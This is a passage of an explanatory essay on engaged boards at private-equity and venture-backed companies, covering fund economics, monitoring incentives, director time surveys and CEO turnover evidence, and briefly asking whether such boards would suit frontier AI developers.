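# Engaged boards in private-equity and venture-backed companies: what the evidence shows, and whether it carries over to frontier AI developers

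## What are private-equity and venture boards, and why would they behave differently?

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee it. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. At a company listed on a stock exchange, most directors are outsiders with other careers who own very little of the company. Private-equity funds, which buy whole companies and sell them some years later, put their own people on the board instead. Venture capitalists, who buy minority stakes in young companies, often do the same. These directors reportedly spend much more time on the job, and researchers have asked whether their companies perform better as a result. An *engaged board* is one whose outside members give substantial time between meetings, have direct access to information and staff, and take part in setting strategy.

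More engaged boards might also help frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because an outside director who visits a few times a year can hardly judge whether a new model is safe to release. Whether they would help depends on why buyout and venture boards are engaged, and on whether anyone holds the kind of stake in an AI developer that would produce the same behaviour.

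### How a buyout fund works

In a buyout, a private-equity fund buys a whole company, usually with a great deal of borrowed money. Pension funds, endowments, insurers and wealthy individuals commit capital to the fund, and a private-equity firm such as Blackstone, Carlyle or KKR decides which companies it buys. Kaplan and Strömberg (2009), in *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity*, set out the usual terms. A fund lasts ten years and can be extended by up to three. The firm has about five years to invest the money and spends the remaining years selling what it bought. The outside investors cannot withdraw early and have little say over the purchases, apart from a few contractual limits such as a cap on how much goes into any one company. The firm normally puts in at least 1% of the capital itself.

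The firm takes an annual fee for this work and a share of the profits, almost always 20%. Kaplan and Strömberg give the example of a $2 billion fund with a 2% fee, which pays the firm $40 million a year for the first five years and less after that. If the fund's companies eventually bring in $6 billion, the profit is $4 billion and the firm's share is $800 million, on top of $300 to $400 million in fees. The people who choose the directors therefore risk mostly other people's money but keep a fifth of any profit.

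The fund typically pays 10 to 40% of the purchase price in equity and borrows the rest. Suppose it buys a company for $1,000 million with $300 million of equity and $700 million of loans. Leaving interest aside, if the company's value rises by 30%, to $1,300 million, the equity doubles to $600 million, and if the value falls by 30%, the equity is worth nothing. The loans also constrain the managers directly, because the company must pay the interest and repayments from its own earnings, which leaves less cash to waste.

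The fund has to return its investors' money, so it plans a sale from the start. Kaplan and Strömberg counted 17,171 buyouts worldwide between 1970 and mid-2007 and put the median holding period at roughly six years. Only 12% of the companies changed hands again within two years. Of the companies that funds had already exited, 38% were sold to another operating company, 24% were sold to another private-equity fund, and 14% were listed on a stock exchange.

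*Private Equity and Corporate Governance*, a preliminary paper by Cornelli and Karakaş (2008), followed the boards of 142 British listed companies that went private between 1998 and 2003, 88 of them with backing from a private-equity fund. In those 88, employees of the fund largely replaced the outside directors. The resulting boards are small. In a 2016 survey of private-equity investors by Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, summarised in UK Private Capital's *Corporate Governance & Management Practices*, more than 90% preferred boards of five to seven members. About three seats went to the investors, one or two to management and one or two to unaffiliated outsiders. UK Private Capital is the industry's trade body and the survey relies on investors' own accounts, though the British data are consistent with them.

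Cornelli and Karakaş think the evidence suggests that boards do real work even when a fund owns nearly all of a company and could simply telephone the chief executive. Funds placed more of their own people on the board in what look like the harder cases, such as companies that changed chief executive after the buyout. Experienced people are scarce, and a fund would be unlikely to use them for a formality.

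### How a venture fund works

A venture fund also invests outside money for a limited number of years and gives its managers a share of the profits, but it buys a minority stake in a young company, which seldom has the steady earnings to support much debt. An investor who likes a business plan gives the entrepreneur a term sheet, a list of conditions for the investment, and the two sides then negotiate a contract. According to Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power*, this takes from a few days to a year.

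Most of the investor's power comes from that contract. Kaplan and Strömberg had examined such agreements in an earlier paper, *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). They found that venture capitalists negotiate separately over rights to cash, board seats, votes, the proceeds of a liquidation and other forms of control, and that many of these rights are conditional. An investor with a fifth of the shares can therefore have much more than a fifth of the say. The usual tools are these:

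- **Preferred shares.** These entitle the investor to money back before the founders receive anything, and the investor can usually convert them into ordinary shares. Say an investor pays $10 million for 25% of a company. If the company sells for $20 million, the investor takes the $10 million back, where an ordinary 25% holding would have brought $5 million. If it sells for $100 million, the investor converts and takes $25 million.
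- **Financing rounds.** The company gets enough money for a year or two and must then raise more. Each round is a fresh negotiation, and existing investors can decline to take part.
- **Veto rights.** The company needs the investors' consent for certain steps, such as selling itself or issuing new shares that rank above theirs.
- **Board seats.** The contract fixes how many directors each group appoints.

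A buyout fund has enough votes to replace the whole board, but a venture capitalist usually doesn't and has to persuade the founders, the other investors or the directors who represent neither group.

### Why an owner would monitor

In a listed company with many small shareholders, nobody is in either position. The shareholders elect directors to supervise the managers for them, and mostly stay uninvolved. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means complained in 1932 that ownership had become separated from control in this way, and economists have since attributed the problem to incentives. Zeckhauser and Pound argue in *Are Large Shareholders Effective Monitors?* that learning enough about the company may cost a small shareholder more than it brings in, and that even an informed small shareholder lacks the votes to change anything. Shareholders can also free-ride, because whoever monitors the company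 bears the whole cost and all shareholders benefit. In the model in Shleifer and Vishny's *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986), one large minority shareholder partly solves this problem.

The condition fits on one line. Let $c$ be the cost of monitoring, $G$ the value it adds to the company, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the shares that a given owner holds. If the owner pays the whole cost, monitoring is worthwhile when

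$$\alpha G > c.$$

If monitoring a company costs the owner who does it $5 million and adds $100 million to the company's value, an owner with 95% of the shares gains $95 million, or $90 million after the cost. An owner with 2% gains only $2 million and loses $3 million overall, so that owner doesn't do the work, even though it would return twenty times its cost to shareholders as a group. An owner needs a 5% stake to break even. An independent director, who is neither an executive of the company nor employed by an investor, might hold 0.01% of the shares and would gain $10,000. The director may still work hard out of duty or concern for reputation, but the shareholding gives little reason to.

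A 95% stake is high for a buyout, since managers get shares too. In 43 American buyouts from 1996 to 2004, Kaplan and Strömberg found that the median management team had 16% of the equity upside. That would leave the fund about 84%, or a net gain of $79 million after the $5 million expense. But most of the fund's gain belongs to its outside investors. If the private-equity firm keeps 20% of the profit on a 95% stake, its own share of the extra $100 million is about $19 million. This is still far more than the $5 million, and some firms also charge the portfolio company a monitoring fee. A venture fund with a fifth of the shares would also come out ahead, gaining $20 million for its $5 million. However, a minority holder lacks the power to act on what it learns, which is why venture capitalists have contractual rights.

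Percentages can mislead when the company is very large. Edmans and Holderness (2016), in *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, point out that some improvements add a fixed sum while others raise the value of the whole company by some proportion. For the second kind, the dollar value of the stake is what counts. Their example is Trian, the investment firm of Nelson Peltz, which held only 2.9% of the chemical company DuPont, but a 2.9% worth $1.7 billion. A restructuring that raised DuPont's value by 1% would have earned Trian $17 million, enough to pay for the monitoring in the example three times over. (Trian did campaign for a break-up. It lost the shareholder vote, but the campaign stirred other large shareholders and the chief executive later left.)

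In the model in *The Effect of a Large Shareholder on Corporate Value*, a bigger stake leads the owner to monitor better but also ties more of the owner's wealth to one company, so beyond some point more concentration does harm. A buyout fund reduces this problem by holding several companies, mostly with other people's money.

Listed companies have more concentrated ownership than the textbook picture suggests, which is an objection to the whole argument. Edmans and Holderness report on 375 randomly chosen American listed companies, using ownership records from about 1995. In 96% of them, at least one shareholder held 5% or more, and in those companies the largest shareholder held 26% on average. By the arithmetic above, nearly all of these companies had an owner with reason to monitor. But when the largest shareholder was an individual, that person or a named representative sat on the board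 in 91% of cases, compared with 5% when it was a mutual fund. Edmans and Holderness themselves call the data dated. Still, the figures suggest that buyouts differ from listed companies more in whether a large owner takes a board seat than in whether there is a large owner.

Another objection is that managers have reasons to perform well even if no shareholder watches them, because they care about their reputations and face competitors. Edmans and Holderness respond that a reputation for good management is valuable only if an owner with enough at stake is hiring, and that competition disciplines a badly run company only if some rival has better incentives.

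In 1989 the economist Michael Jensen combined these ideas in the best-known case for buyouts. As Kaplan and Strömberg summarise it, he argued that private equity was a better form of organisation than the typical listed corporation because the funds had concentrated stakes, strong incentives for their staff and a small head office, while their companies had heavy debt, performance pay and active governance. He expected it to become the dominant form. Within a few years the market for high-risk bonds had crashed and several large buyouts had gone bankrupt, although the industry later recovered and grew well past its old size.

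In congressional testimony that year, republished as *Active Investors, LBOs, and the Privatization of Bankruptcy* (2010), Jensen said that buyouts replace direct monitoring with incentives from pay and ownership. On that view, an active board might be incidental. The firms have also changed since he wrote. He found an average of 13 investment professionals at seven large partnerships, while KKR alone reported 139 in 2007. *The Agency Costs of Multi-Product Private Equity Suites* argues that the industry now consists of complex global conglomerates and that his thesis is overdue for reassessment.

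### Why the effect of the board is hard to measure

Suppose companies do improve after a buyout. There are two reasons to hesitate before crediting the board.

One is that funds choose their companies. If they are good at spotting businesses about to improve, those businesses would have improved under any owner, and the difference in results is a *selection effect*. Selection can also make boards look worse than they are. Cornelli and Karakaş found that funds took a larger share of the seats in companies that later proved slow to sell, presumably because they had expected trouble. Simply comparing those companies with the rest could make it look as if attentive directors cause delay. The available records are another source of bias. Private companies in the United States need not publish accounts, so many American studies cover only buyouts that issued public debt or later listed their shares,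 and these may be unusual. Kaplan and Strömberg regard studies from France and Sweden as free of this problem because private companies' accounts are available there.

The other reason is that a buyout changes many things at once. The company takes on debt, the managers get a large shareholding they can't sell until the fund does, ownership passes to one investor, and a new board arrives, often with consultants. Any of these could raise profits. Cornelli and Karakaş partly address this by comparing the fund-backed deals with 42 pure management buyouts, in which the managers took the company private. Those companies also had concentrated ownership, but no fund on the board; the outside directors left and only managers remained. The comparison is useful but rough, because the fund-backed companies were worth $328 million on average and the management buyouts $55 million.

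Researchers have two standard tools for such problems. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. If profit margins rise from 10% to 14% at bought companies and from 10% to 12% at similar companies that no fund bought, the estimated effect is two percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the buyout, which is false if funds pick companies that were already about to improve. Even a perfect estimate would measure the combined effect of the board, the debt, the pay and everything else the buyout changed.

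An *instrumental variable* is something that changes how involved an investor is and affects the company's results only through that involvement. For example, an airline might open a direct flight between a venture capitalist's city and a start-up's, making visits easier for reasons unrelated to the start-up's prospects. If companies on such routes then do better than others, the investor's involvement is a plausible cause. However, the flight might also help the start-up in other ways, such as by bringing customers, which would weaken that conclusion.

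Good instruments are rare, and Edmans and Holderness know of no credible one for large shareholdings. They warn that insisting on one would limit researchers to narrow questions, and recommend testing the rival explanations directly. Kaplan and Strömberg describe such a test, a 1994 study by Ofek of buyouts that management supported but the board or shareholders rejected. If buyouts succeeded only because funds and managers knew that good times were coming, these companies should have prospered anyway. Ofek found no improvement in their operations and no unusual stock returns. This counts against pure selection, at least for buyouts of that period, and Kaplan and Strömberg would like to see the test repeated on newer ones. However, the test can't separate the board's contribution from that of the debt or the managers' shares.

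## How much time do buyout directors spend, and what do they know?

The most detailed comparison of buyout and listed-company boards is *Private Equity vs PLC Boards in the U.K.* (Acharya, Kehoe and Reyner, 2008). It reported that outside directors spent an average of 54 days a year on a buyout company and 19 on a listed one. They spent nearly all of the extra time between board meetings.

The main evidence is 20 long interviews with chairs and chief executives who had served on the boards of both listed and buyout companies in the previous five years. The listed companies were in the FTSE 100 or FTSE 250, which together cover the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The buyout companies were typically worth more than £500 million. Acharya and colleagues also gathered data on the composition, meetings and pay of every FTSE 100 board, and asked the company secretaries of ten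 FTSE 100 companies how their directors spent their time. For buyouts, they had basic facts about 66 British boards, all from deals by 12 leading funds between 1996 and 2004.

### Where the extra days go

British companies call their outside directors non-executives. In a buyout, the term covers both the fund's own partners and independent directors. The table shows average days a year per person. The first two columns come from the interviews and the third from the company secretaries.

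| | Buyout companies | Listed companies | Ten FTSE 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive, formal meetings | 17 | 16 | 20 |
| Non-executive, informal contact | 37 | 3 | 5 |
| **Non-executive, total** | **54** | **19** | **25** |
| Chair, formal meetings | 20 | 31 | 40 |
| Chair, informal contact | 50 | 59 | 97 |
| **Chair, total** | **70** | **90** | **137** |

A non-executive director of a buyout company spent 17 days in board and committee meetings, only one more than a non-executive of a listed company. The other 34 days of the 35-day gap came from site visits, phone calls, emails and unscheduled meetings with executives. This informal contact took up 69% of a buyout director's time and 18% of a listed director's. Holding more board meetings would therefore do little to make a listed board resemble a buyout board. FTSE 100 non-executives already spent more days in formal meetings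 than buyout directors did.

Chairs, by contrast, spent less time on the role at buyout companies. They gave 70 days a year, compared with 90 at listed companies and 137 at FTSE 100 companies. All three groups spent roughly 70% of that time in informal contact.

The buyout boards in the interviews had 5.2 outside directors on average, the listed boards in the interviews had 7.0, and FTSE 100 boards had 7.6. If those counts include the chair, as seems likely, the outside directors together gave roughly 297 days a year to a buyout company, 204 to a listed company in the interviews, and 302 to a FTSE 100 company. So the largest listed companies got as much of their outside directors' time as buyout companies did, although they are also much bigger businesses to keep track of. Buyout directors shared the informal contact more evenly, with the chair accounting for about a quarter of it, compared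 with about three quarters at the listed companies. Most outside directors of a listed company therefore probably learn what has happened since the last meeting from the chair or the executives, whereas in a buyout several of them have seen it for themselves.

Fifty-four days is about a fifth of a working year. A fund partner who sat on four boards at that rate would spend 216 days on them, so being a director would be their main job. Most directors of listed companies fit the role around other work. The study averages fund partners and independent directors together, so it's impossible to tell whether the independents gave anything like 54 days. This matters because a company without a fund behind it would have to rely on independents alone.

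Buyout directors' hours also vary more, rising in the first 100 days after the purchase and again as the sale approaches. Directors of listed companies can work just as intensely for a while, but usually because of a takeover bid or a crisis.

### What the directors learn

A buyout director starts with an advantage because the fund investigates the company closely before buying it. This due diligence forces the fund to understand the business and write a concrete plan for it. The non-executives then effectively all join at once and work from that plan, whereas directors of a listed company join one by one, after an induction that usually lasts a day or two. About 90% of the interviewees rated the induction at their buyout company as high quality, while only a third said the same of their listed company. Acharya and colleagues recommend that listed companies lengthen their inductions to between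 five and ten days. Even that would be a weak substitute for due diligence, which a fund pays for because it is about to risk a large sum of money.

In the first 100 days, the better funds settle on a few initiatives and the measures that will track them. These measures focus more on cash than those used by a listed company's board, because a buyout company usually has a lot of interest to pay and can't pay it with profit reported on goods that customers haven't paid for yet. The board then reviews the measures in detail and examines one or two areas in depth at each meeting.

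At the ten FTSE 100 companies, by contrast, routine or planned items took more than 70% of meeting time. Formal presentations typically took more than half, and only about 20% was spent on performance. Interviewees described listed boards as attentive to quarterly profit targets and anxious not to surprise the market. Acharya and colleagues find this understandable in many respects, since a listed board has to make sure that distant shareholders get an accurate picture.

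Directors who work for the fund can also ask its junior staff to analyse data. The comparison of days leaves out the analysts' time, so it understates the difference in effort. Activist investors who join listed boards often insist on a budget for similar help. Acharya and colleagues suggest that listed companies give their chairs and non-executives modest staff support.

Directors also depend on what executives are willing to tell them. The interviewees said that executives of listed companies often see the board as a possible threat and try to keep it at a distance, while the non-executives suspect that they aren't hearing everything. They found executives of buyout companies more open and more willing to accept help. All the interviewees who compared the two described their buyout boards as fully aligned, meaning that executives and non-executives wanted the same thing, but they said this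 of only 46% of the listed boards. An obvious reason is that the top executives and usually the independent directors of a buyout company own shares that pay off when the fund sells it. FTSE 100 non-executives held 0.01% of their company on average and received a basic fee of just over £50,000, and the British governance code discouraged performance-based pay for them.

Frequent contact gives directors what economists call *soft information*, which means judgments that don't appear in the accounts, such as whether a chief executive is competent or just lucky. It can also make directors fond of the people they are supposed to judge. The interviews contain little evidence of how often that happens.

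The two kinds of board differed most clearly in who set strategy. In almost every buyout the board led, with the directors shaping the plan together and the executives carrying it out. Buyout boards often proposed acquisitions themselves. None of the interviewees said a listed board led on strategy. Seventy per cent said it "accompanied" management by challenging and adjusting its proposals, and 30% said it simply followed. Common complaints were that listed boards got involved too late, spent too little time on strategy and never saw a credible alternative to management's proposal.

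Leading on strategy has a drawback that the study doesn't discuss. Directors who designed a plan have to admit their own mistake if they conclude that it is failing. In a buyout, they eventually learn from the sale price if they were wrong. If there is no sale price, or if the harm falls on people outside the company, it is less clear that the directors who know most about a plan are the best people to stop it.

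### How the interviewees rated the two kinds of board

Fifteen of the 20 interviewees thought buyout boards clearly added more value, and none thought listed boards did. They also gave scores from 1 (poor) to 5 (world class):

| | Buyout boards | Listed boards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall effectiveness | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Strategic leadership | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Performance management | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Stakeholder management | 4.8 | 3.3 |
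| Management development and succession | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Governance (audit, compliance and risk) | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Buyout boards scored high on stakeholder management mostly because their main shareholder is represented on the board, which makes dealing with shareholders simple. The chair and chief executive of a listed company may spend up to a tenth of their time talking to investors who want different things. But buyout boards were less experienced and less skilled at dealing with unions, the media and pressure groups, as their poor response to public criticism of the industry in 2007 had shown.

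Listed boards scored higher on two items, one of which was management development. Buyout boards watch the chief executive and the finance director closely and replace them quickly, but pay little attention to anyone below them or to who might be needed in ten years. "Their interest in management development is frustratingly narrow", one interviewee said. The fund expects to sell the company within a few years, so a later owner would get most of the benefit of training successors.

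The other was governance, which here means audit, compliance and the control of risk. Listed boards had thorough committees and followed the governance code closely, though several interviewees complained of box-ticking and excessive caution. Buyout boards had simpler processes and covered less, but the interviewees thought their directors understood operational and financial risks better and were more skilled at managing risk rather than avoiding it. At an AI developer, an outside director who has to judge the safety of a new model needs the detailed understanding that buyout directors seem to have, but also formal controls, which the interviewees thought were better at listed companies.

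### How much weight the interviews can bear

The design's one real strength is that the same 20 people rated both kinds of board, so a generous or harsh rater would have pushed both scores in the same direction. The hours can also be partly checked, but only for listed companies. The company secretaries of the ten FTSE 100 companies estimated that informal contact took up 20% of a non-executive's time, close to the interviewees' 18%. The data on the 66 buyouts covered composition and focus, so the figure of 54 days comes only from the interviews. The interviewees were chairs and chief executives, so many of them were presumably estimating how other people spent their time.

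With only 20 respondents, a few different answers could have erased some of the gaps in the scores. The listed boards' lead of 0.3 on management development is a total of six points across all respondents, so it would have vanished if six people had each moved their two scores one point closer together. The lead of 0.4 on governance is a total of eight points. The gap of 1.7 on performance management is a total of 34 points, which a few odd answers couldn't have produced.

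The interviewees had reasons to prefer buyout boards. Executives typically hold much more valuable incentives in a buyout and face less public scrutiny, and people who disliked the experience may not have repeated it. The interviewees were also largely rating how much the board added to the company's value, which is what buyout boards exist to raise. Asked for the board's main priorities, 90% named value creation for buyout companies and 25% for listed ones. An employee or a regulator might have scored the same boards differently.

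The sample also leans towards success, because all 66 buyouts came from leading funds and the interviewees had sat on the boards of large companies. A board with an inexperienced partner from a small fund may work very differently. The study appeared in August 2008, so it describes boards in the years of cheap debt before the financial crisis.

Acharya was an academic who directed the Private Equity Institute at London Business School. Kehoe had founded the European private-equity practice of the consultancy McKinsey, and Reyner was a partner at MWM Consulting, which recruits directors. Among other things, they advise listed companies to ask directors for more days, raise their pay to match and give them more analytical support. Firms like McKinsey and MWM could profit from that advice, although this doesn't make it wrong. The three say that they don't offer a comprehensive picture, and the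 same warning appears in McKinsey's own summary, *The voice of experience*.

The study is good evidence of how experienced insiders see the two kinds of board. The difference in informal contact is so large that it would probably also appear in a better sample, though the exact ratio might change. The interviews cannot show that the extra time made the companies more valuable, and the interviewees disagreed about how much the difference depends on ownership.

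### What the funds themselves report

In a larger survey, reported in *What Do Private Equity Firms Say They Do?* (2015), Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov put 92 questions to private-equity firms themselves, mostly in 2012. They approached 136 firms where one of the three knew a senior investor or could get an introduction. Seventy-nine firms answered at least some of the questions, and 64 of them finished. The 79 managed more than $750 billion, and the 64 included 11 of the world's 25 largest private-equity firms.

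This survey is the source of UK Private Capital's figures on small boards, where the fund gets about three of the five to seven seats. Of the firms surveyed, 47% wanted a board of seven and 33% wanted five. Boards in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small American listed companies, have an average of 10.3 members (Sikora, 2025, *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*). On the typical buyout board, the fund has more seats than either management or the unaffiliated outsiders, but not a majority. It hardly needs one, since it can usually replace the whole board.

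The firms said they actively advised on strategic choices in 87.5% of their deals, and the median firm claimed to do so in all of them. This agrees with the British interviews about who leads on strategy. But "actively advised" is a loose standard that covers a partner who calls the chief executive every week and perhaps one who only comments on the annual plan. The firms reported shares of deals rather than days, so their answers can't confirm the 54-day figure.

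The survey is more informative about who does the work. Many firms employ *operating partners*, whose experience is in running companies rather than in finance. They helped identify ways of adding value in 45% of deals before the purchase and 51% afterwards. Outside consultants did so in 37% before and 27% afterwards. About two thirds of the firms had senior advisers or an advisory board, whose members might help investigate a target, sit on a portfolio company's board or advise its managers. Still, only 16% of the firms' professional staff worked exclusively on improving companies, while almost three quarters worked on finding and completing deals.

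Firms varied widely in their approach. Gompers and colleagues sorted the 58 firms with complete data into three groups by their answers. The 16 firms in one group used operating partners in 92% of their deals on average, compared with 13% for the 23 firms in another. That second group put more emphasis on buying low and selling high. Firms whose founders had worked in finance tended towards that approach, while those whose founders came from other private-equity firms were the most involved in operations. A single figure for "the buyout director" hides these differences, and the leading funds in the British study may well have been closer to the more involved firms.

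Gompers and colleagues considered whether the firms were flattering themselves. Each firm answered anonymously and gained nothing for itself by exaggerating, but some may have wanted to improve the industry's image. Gompers and colleagues thought this likeliest in the questions about adding value, and unlikely in those about boards. The claim to be active in nearly every deal sits somewhere between the two. An investor who charges for active ownership is not going to describe it as occasional. (Gompers and Kaplan had also both done consulting work for private-equity investors, as the paper discloses.)

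### Have listed boards caught up?

Directors of listed companies appear to work longer hours than they did in 2008, though estimates vary between surveys. Sikora reports that the National Association of Corporate Directors found that US independent directors' time rose over a decade from less than 250 hours a year to more than 300, or from about 31 eight-hour days to 38. Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) gives a lower figure of 242 hours, or 30 days, even though it includes travel, preparation and informal contact. An earlier edition gave 321 hours, based on a follow-up with only 95 directors, so the difference of a quarter between editions is unlikely to reflect a real fall in workload.

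In the Spencer Stuart surveys, directors of private companies reported spending only 148 hours on board work in 2024 and 150 in the earlier edition, far less than directors of listed companies. These private companies aren't specifically buyouts, but the figures show that being private evidently isn't enough to give a company an engaged board.

Deloitte's *Non-executive director fees* (2023) estimated that a typical non-executive of a listed British company gave 35 to 45 days a year, up from 22 to 36 in 2013. The estimate comes from polls of people attending Deloitte's webinars, of whom 45% chose that range and about a third chose 30 days or fewer. The 2013 range is mostly above the 19 and 25 days in the 2008 study, which suggests that the two sources measure somewhat different things. Companies themselves disclose lower figures. Board Agenda's *UK non executive directors pay falls in real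 terms* (2025) reports an analysis by the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal, which found that few FTSE 100 companies state how much time they expect, and that those that do ask for 14 to 30 days. These figures may be minimums that directors routinely exceed. Alvarez & Marsal say that the time commitment has risen, though Board Agenda calls the evidence for this widespread but anecdotal. Deloitte and Alvarez & Marsal were both arguing that directors deserve better pay, so neither had a reason to understate the workload.

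Buyout directors, like listed ones, have probably become busier. If their time rose by the 20 to 40% that Deloitte estimates for listed companies, they would now give 65 to 76 days a year, and the gap would be about 30 days. If they still gave 54 days and Deloitte's range is right, the gap would have shrunk from 35 days to between 9 and 19. A more recent comparison fits the first case better. Becker's Hospital Review's *A discreet leadership role gets tougher* relays a McKinsey specialist's estimate, made on a podcast, that directors now give 32 to 33 days a year and that boards of companies backed by private equity spend nearly twice as much time as public ones. In 2008 the ratio was nearly three to one for listed companies in general and just over two to one for the FTSE 100. So the gap has probably narrowed as a ratio, at least outside the largest companies, but may hardly have narrowed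 in days. A podcast remark is weak evidence for either conclusion, and a proper repeat of the 2008 comparison would be more useful than another survey of listed directors alone.

In Deloitte's polls, the largest group of respondents (33%) said that the biggest increase in their time had come from chairing committees. Another 28% pointed to general commitments, which include board meetings and time within the business. Much of the extra work therefore seems to be formal, whereas the buyout directors' extra days in 2008 were almost entirely informal. McKinsey's *How public-company boards can thrive by adopting private equity practices*, which draws on the firm's 2024 survey of directors, reports that private-equity boards also spend 21% more of their meeting time on strategic initiatives than public boards do.

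Directors' access to information has improved. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 200 directors of American listed companies, 47% said their board always or often received real-time or near-real-time operating data between meetings. Executives have also become more satisfied with their boards. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey run with The Conference Board, found that 41% of executives rated their board excellent or good, up from 29% in 2021.

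Few listed directors seem to want more time with the people who produce their company's numbers, which is different from seeing those numbers in a live data feed. When Corporate Board Member asked directors how they would improve oversight, 58% chose more time for strategic planning. Only 17% wanted more direct contact with employees at various levels, and 12% wanted more with senior executives other than the chief executive.

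## Do buyout boards dismiss chief executives more often?

Private-equity funds have a reputation for replacing weak chief executives quickly, and the British interviewees said the same of buyout boards. Company records support this for the months around the purchase. The evidence for later years is less clear because the main British and American studies disagree.

### At the purchase and afterwards

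In *CEO Turnover in LBOs* (leveraged buyouts), Cornelli and Karakaş returned to the 88 British listed companies that funds took private between 1998 and 2003. They followed each board until the fund sold the company or until the end of 2009, and paired each company with one of similar size in the same industry that stayed listed. The study is still a working paper, posted in 2013 and last revised in December 2015.

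After the buyout, the average board shrank from 6.5 directors to about 5.5. Outside directors' share of the seats fell from more than 40% to less than 20%, while employees of the fund took 33%. Executives and other insiders still had a slight majority on average, even though the funds owned at least 90% of the equity.

In 46 of the 88 deals, or 52%, the chief executive changed during the transition, which runs from the announcement of the buyout to the first settled board after it. Cornelli and Karakaş treat these changes separately because they reflect a new owner's preference, formed before the new board has had time to watch anyone at work. Outside the transition, they divided the number of changes by the number of years observed to get an annual turnover rate:

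| | Before the buyout | After the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Bought companies | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| Matched companies that stayed listed | 16.5% | 14.4% |

Turnover fell by 5.3 percentage points in the bought companies and by 2.1 points in the matched ones, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a fall of 3.2 points a year. This result is tentative because the gaps between 14.5% and 9.2% and between 9.2% and 14.4% are both significant only at the 10% level, and Cornelli and Karakaş don't report a test of the smaller 3.2-point difference.

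The low rate after the transition doesn't make up for the many changes during it. The funds held these companies for about 4.5 years on average. If every year carries the same risk, and a change in one year has no effect on the chance of another, the probability of at least one change in a buyout is

$$1-(1-0.52)\times(1-0.092)^{4.5}\approx 0.69,$$

and the probability in a matched listed company is

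$$1-(1-0.144)^{4.5}\approx 0.50.$$

A chief executive in office when a buyout is announced has roughly a 31% chance of still being there when the fund sells, compared with 50% over 4.5 years in a listed company. The comparison slightly favours the listed company, which has no transition to get through. Adding a year to the listed company's period to adjust for this lowers its chief executive's chance of staying to 43%.

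The assumption that years are independent is probably wrong. Turnover after the buyout was higher, relative to its earlier level, in companies that had already replaced their chief executive during the transition. If every later change had happened in those companies, only 52% of buyouts would have had any change, so the true figure probably lies between 52% and 69%. Repeated changes at the same companies would also lower the figure for listed companies.

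These figures also count retirements and resignations, not just dismissals. A buyout chief executive who holds shares has a good reason not to resign before the sale. Some of the fall to 9.2% could therefore come from fewer people leaving by choice rather than fewer dismissals.

American studies agree that many changes come early. *CEO Turnover in Private Equity Sponsored Leveraged Buyouts* (Gong and Wu, 2011) finds that 51% of companies in 126 buyouts between 1990 and 2006 changed chief executive within two years of the announcement. At the annual rate of the matched British companies, the two-year figure would be 27%. The boards were more likely to replace the chief executive if the company had earned a low return on its assets before the buyout, or if it had little debt and a lot of undistributed cash. Gong and Wu take this combination of low debt and high cash as a sign that managers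 could waste money. The boards also tended to replace entrenched chief executives, whom boards of listed companies generally leave in place.

*The Market for CEOs* (Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, 2022) followed 192 American buyouts made between 2010 and 2016, each worth more than $1 billion, up to the end of 2021. By then 71% of the companies had changed chief executive, and 28% had done so at least twice. The annual turnover rate was 15.4%, or 14.2% without the first year, compared with 11.7% in an earlier study of listed companies. On these figures, buyout chief executives remain slightly less secure than those of listed companies even after the first year, which differs from the British result for the later years.

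The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The median British company was worth $105 million and the median American one $1.7 billion. The American study also has no matched group, so its 11.7% comes from a different set of companies. Probably more important, Gompers and colleagues kept following a company after one fund sold it to another, which happened in about a quarter of their deals, whereas Cornelli and Karakaş stopped at the first sale. A second fund may well bring in its own chief executive, and the American study would count that as ordinary turnover. Funds clearly replace more chief executives over the whole period of ownership, but the evidence that they are more patient than listed boards later in that period comes from one small British sample.

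Two consultancies published figures in 2026 that suggest the overall rate is still high. In AlixPartners' *Nearly two-thirds of private equity firms replace portfolio company CEOs* (2026), 65% of private-equity firms reported a change of chief executive during the holding period, and only 9% said they rarely made one. The survey had 427 respondents, 174 of them from private-equity firms. The 65% is apparently a share of firms rather than of the companies they own, so it isn't directly comparable with the 71%. *The CEO Decision* (Taylor and Hammond, 2026), a study by the executive-search firm Russell Reynolds, covers 196 European companies that large funds sold between 2020 and 2025. It gives the timing of a change for 135 of them, which suggests that about 69% had at least one. Both firms sell advice on leadership, so they benefit if the subject seems urgent.

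### Why a well-informed board may react less to poor results

Researchers often judge a board by its *turnover-performance sensitivity*, meaning how much more likely it is to replace the chief executive when measured results are poor. Michael Weisbach found in 1988 that listed boards with more outside directors were more sensitive, and many took this as a sign that outsiders monitor better. Cornelli and Karakaş consider another explanation, that outside directors react to measured results because they have little other information.

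Suppose 20 out of 100 chief executives aren't up to the job. A bad year happens to 60% of the weak ones and 30% of the capable ones, so 12 weak and 24 capable chief executives have a bad year. A board that sees only the results and dismisses after every bad year removes all 36, two thirds of whom are capable, and keeps the eight weak ones who had a good year. A board that knows its chief executive well enough to judge correctly removes only the 20 weak ones. That is 12 of the 36 who had a bad year and 8 of the 64 who had a good one.

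The better-informed board dismisses fewer chief executives and gets every decision right, but it looks less vigilant because its dismissals depend less on results. It dismisses 33% after a bad year and 12.5% after a good one, a gap of about 21 percentage points, compared with 100 points for the board that sees only results. But a board that paid no attention and dismissed one in five at random would have no gap, so a small gap doesn't by itself show that a board is well informed.

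It isn't certain that the British buyout boards were less sensitive to performance in the first place. Cornelli and Karakaş tested whether a fall in the profit margin made a change of chief executive more likely the following year. Across all the buyouts and matched companies, they found no significant difference in sensitivity. A difference appeared only when they compared the buyouts that had changed chief executive during the transition with the listed companies matched to them. In that comparison, the link between margins and turnover was roughly ten times as strong in the listed companies (a coefficient of –0.21, against about –0.02 for the buyouts).

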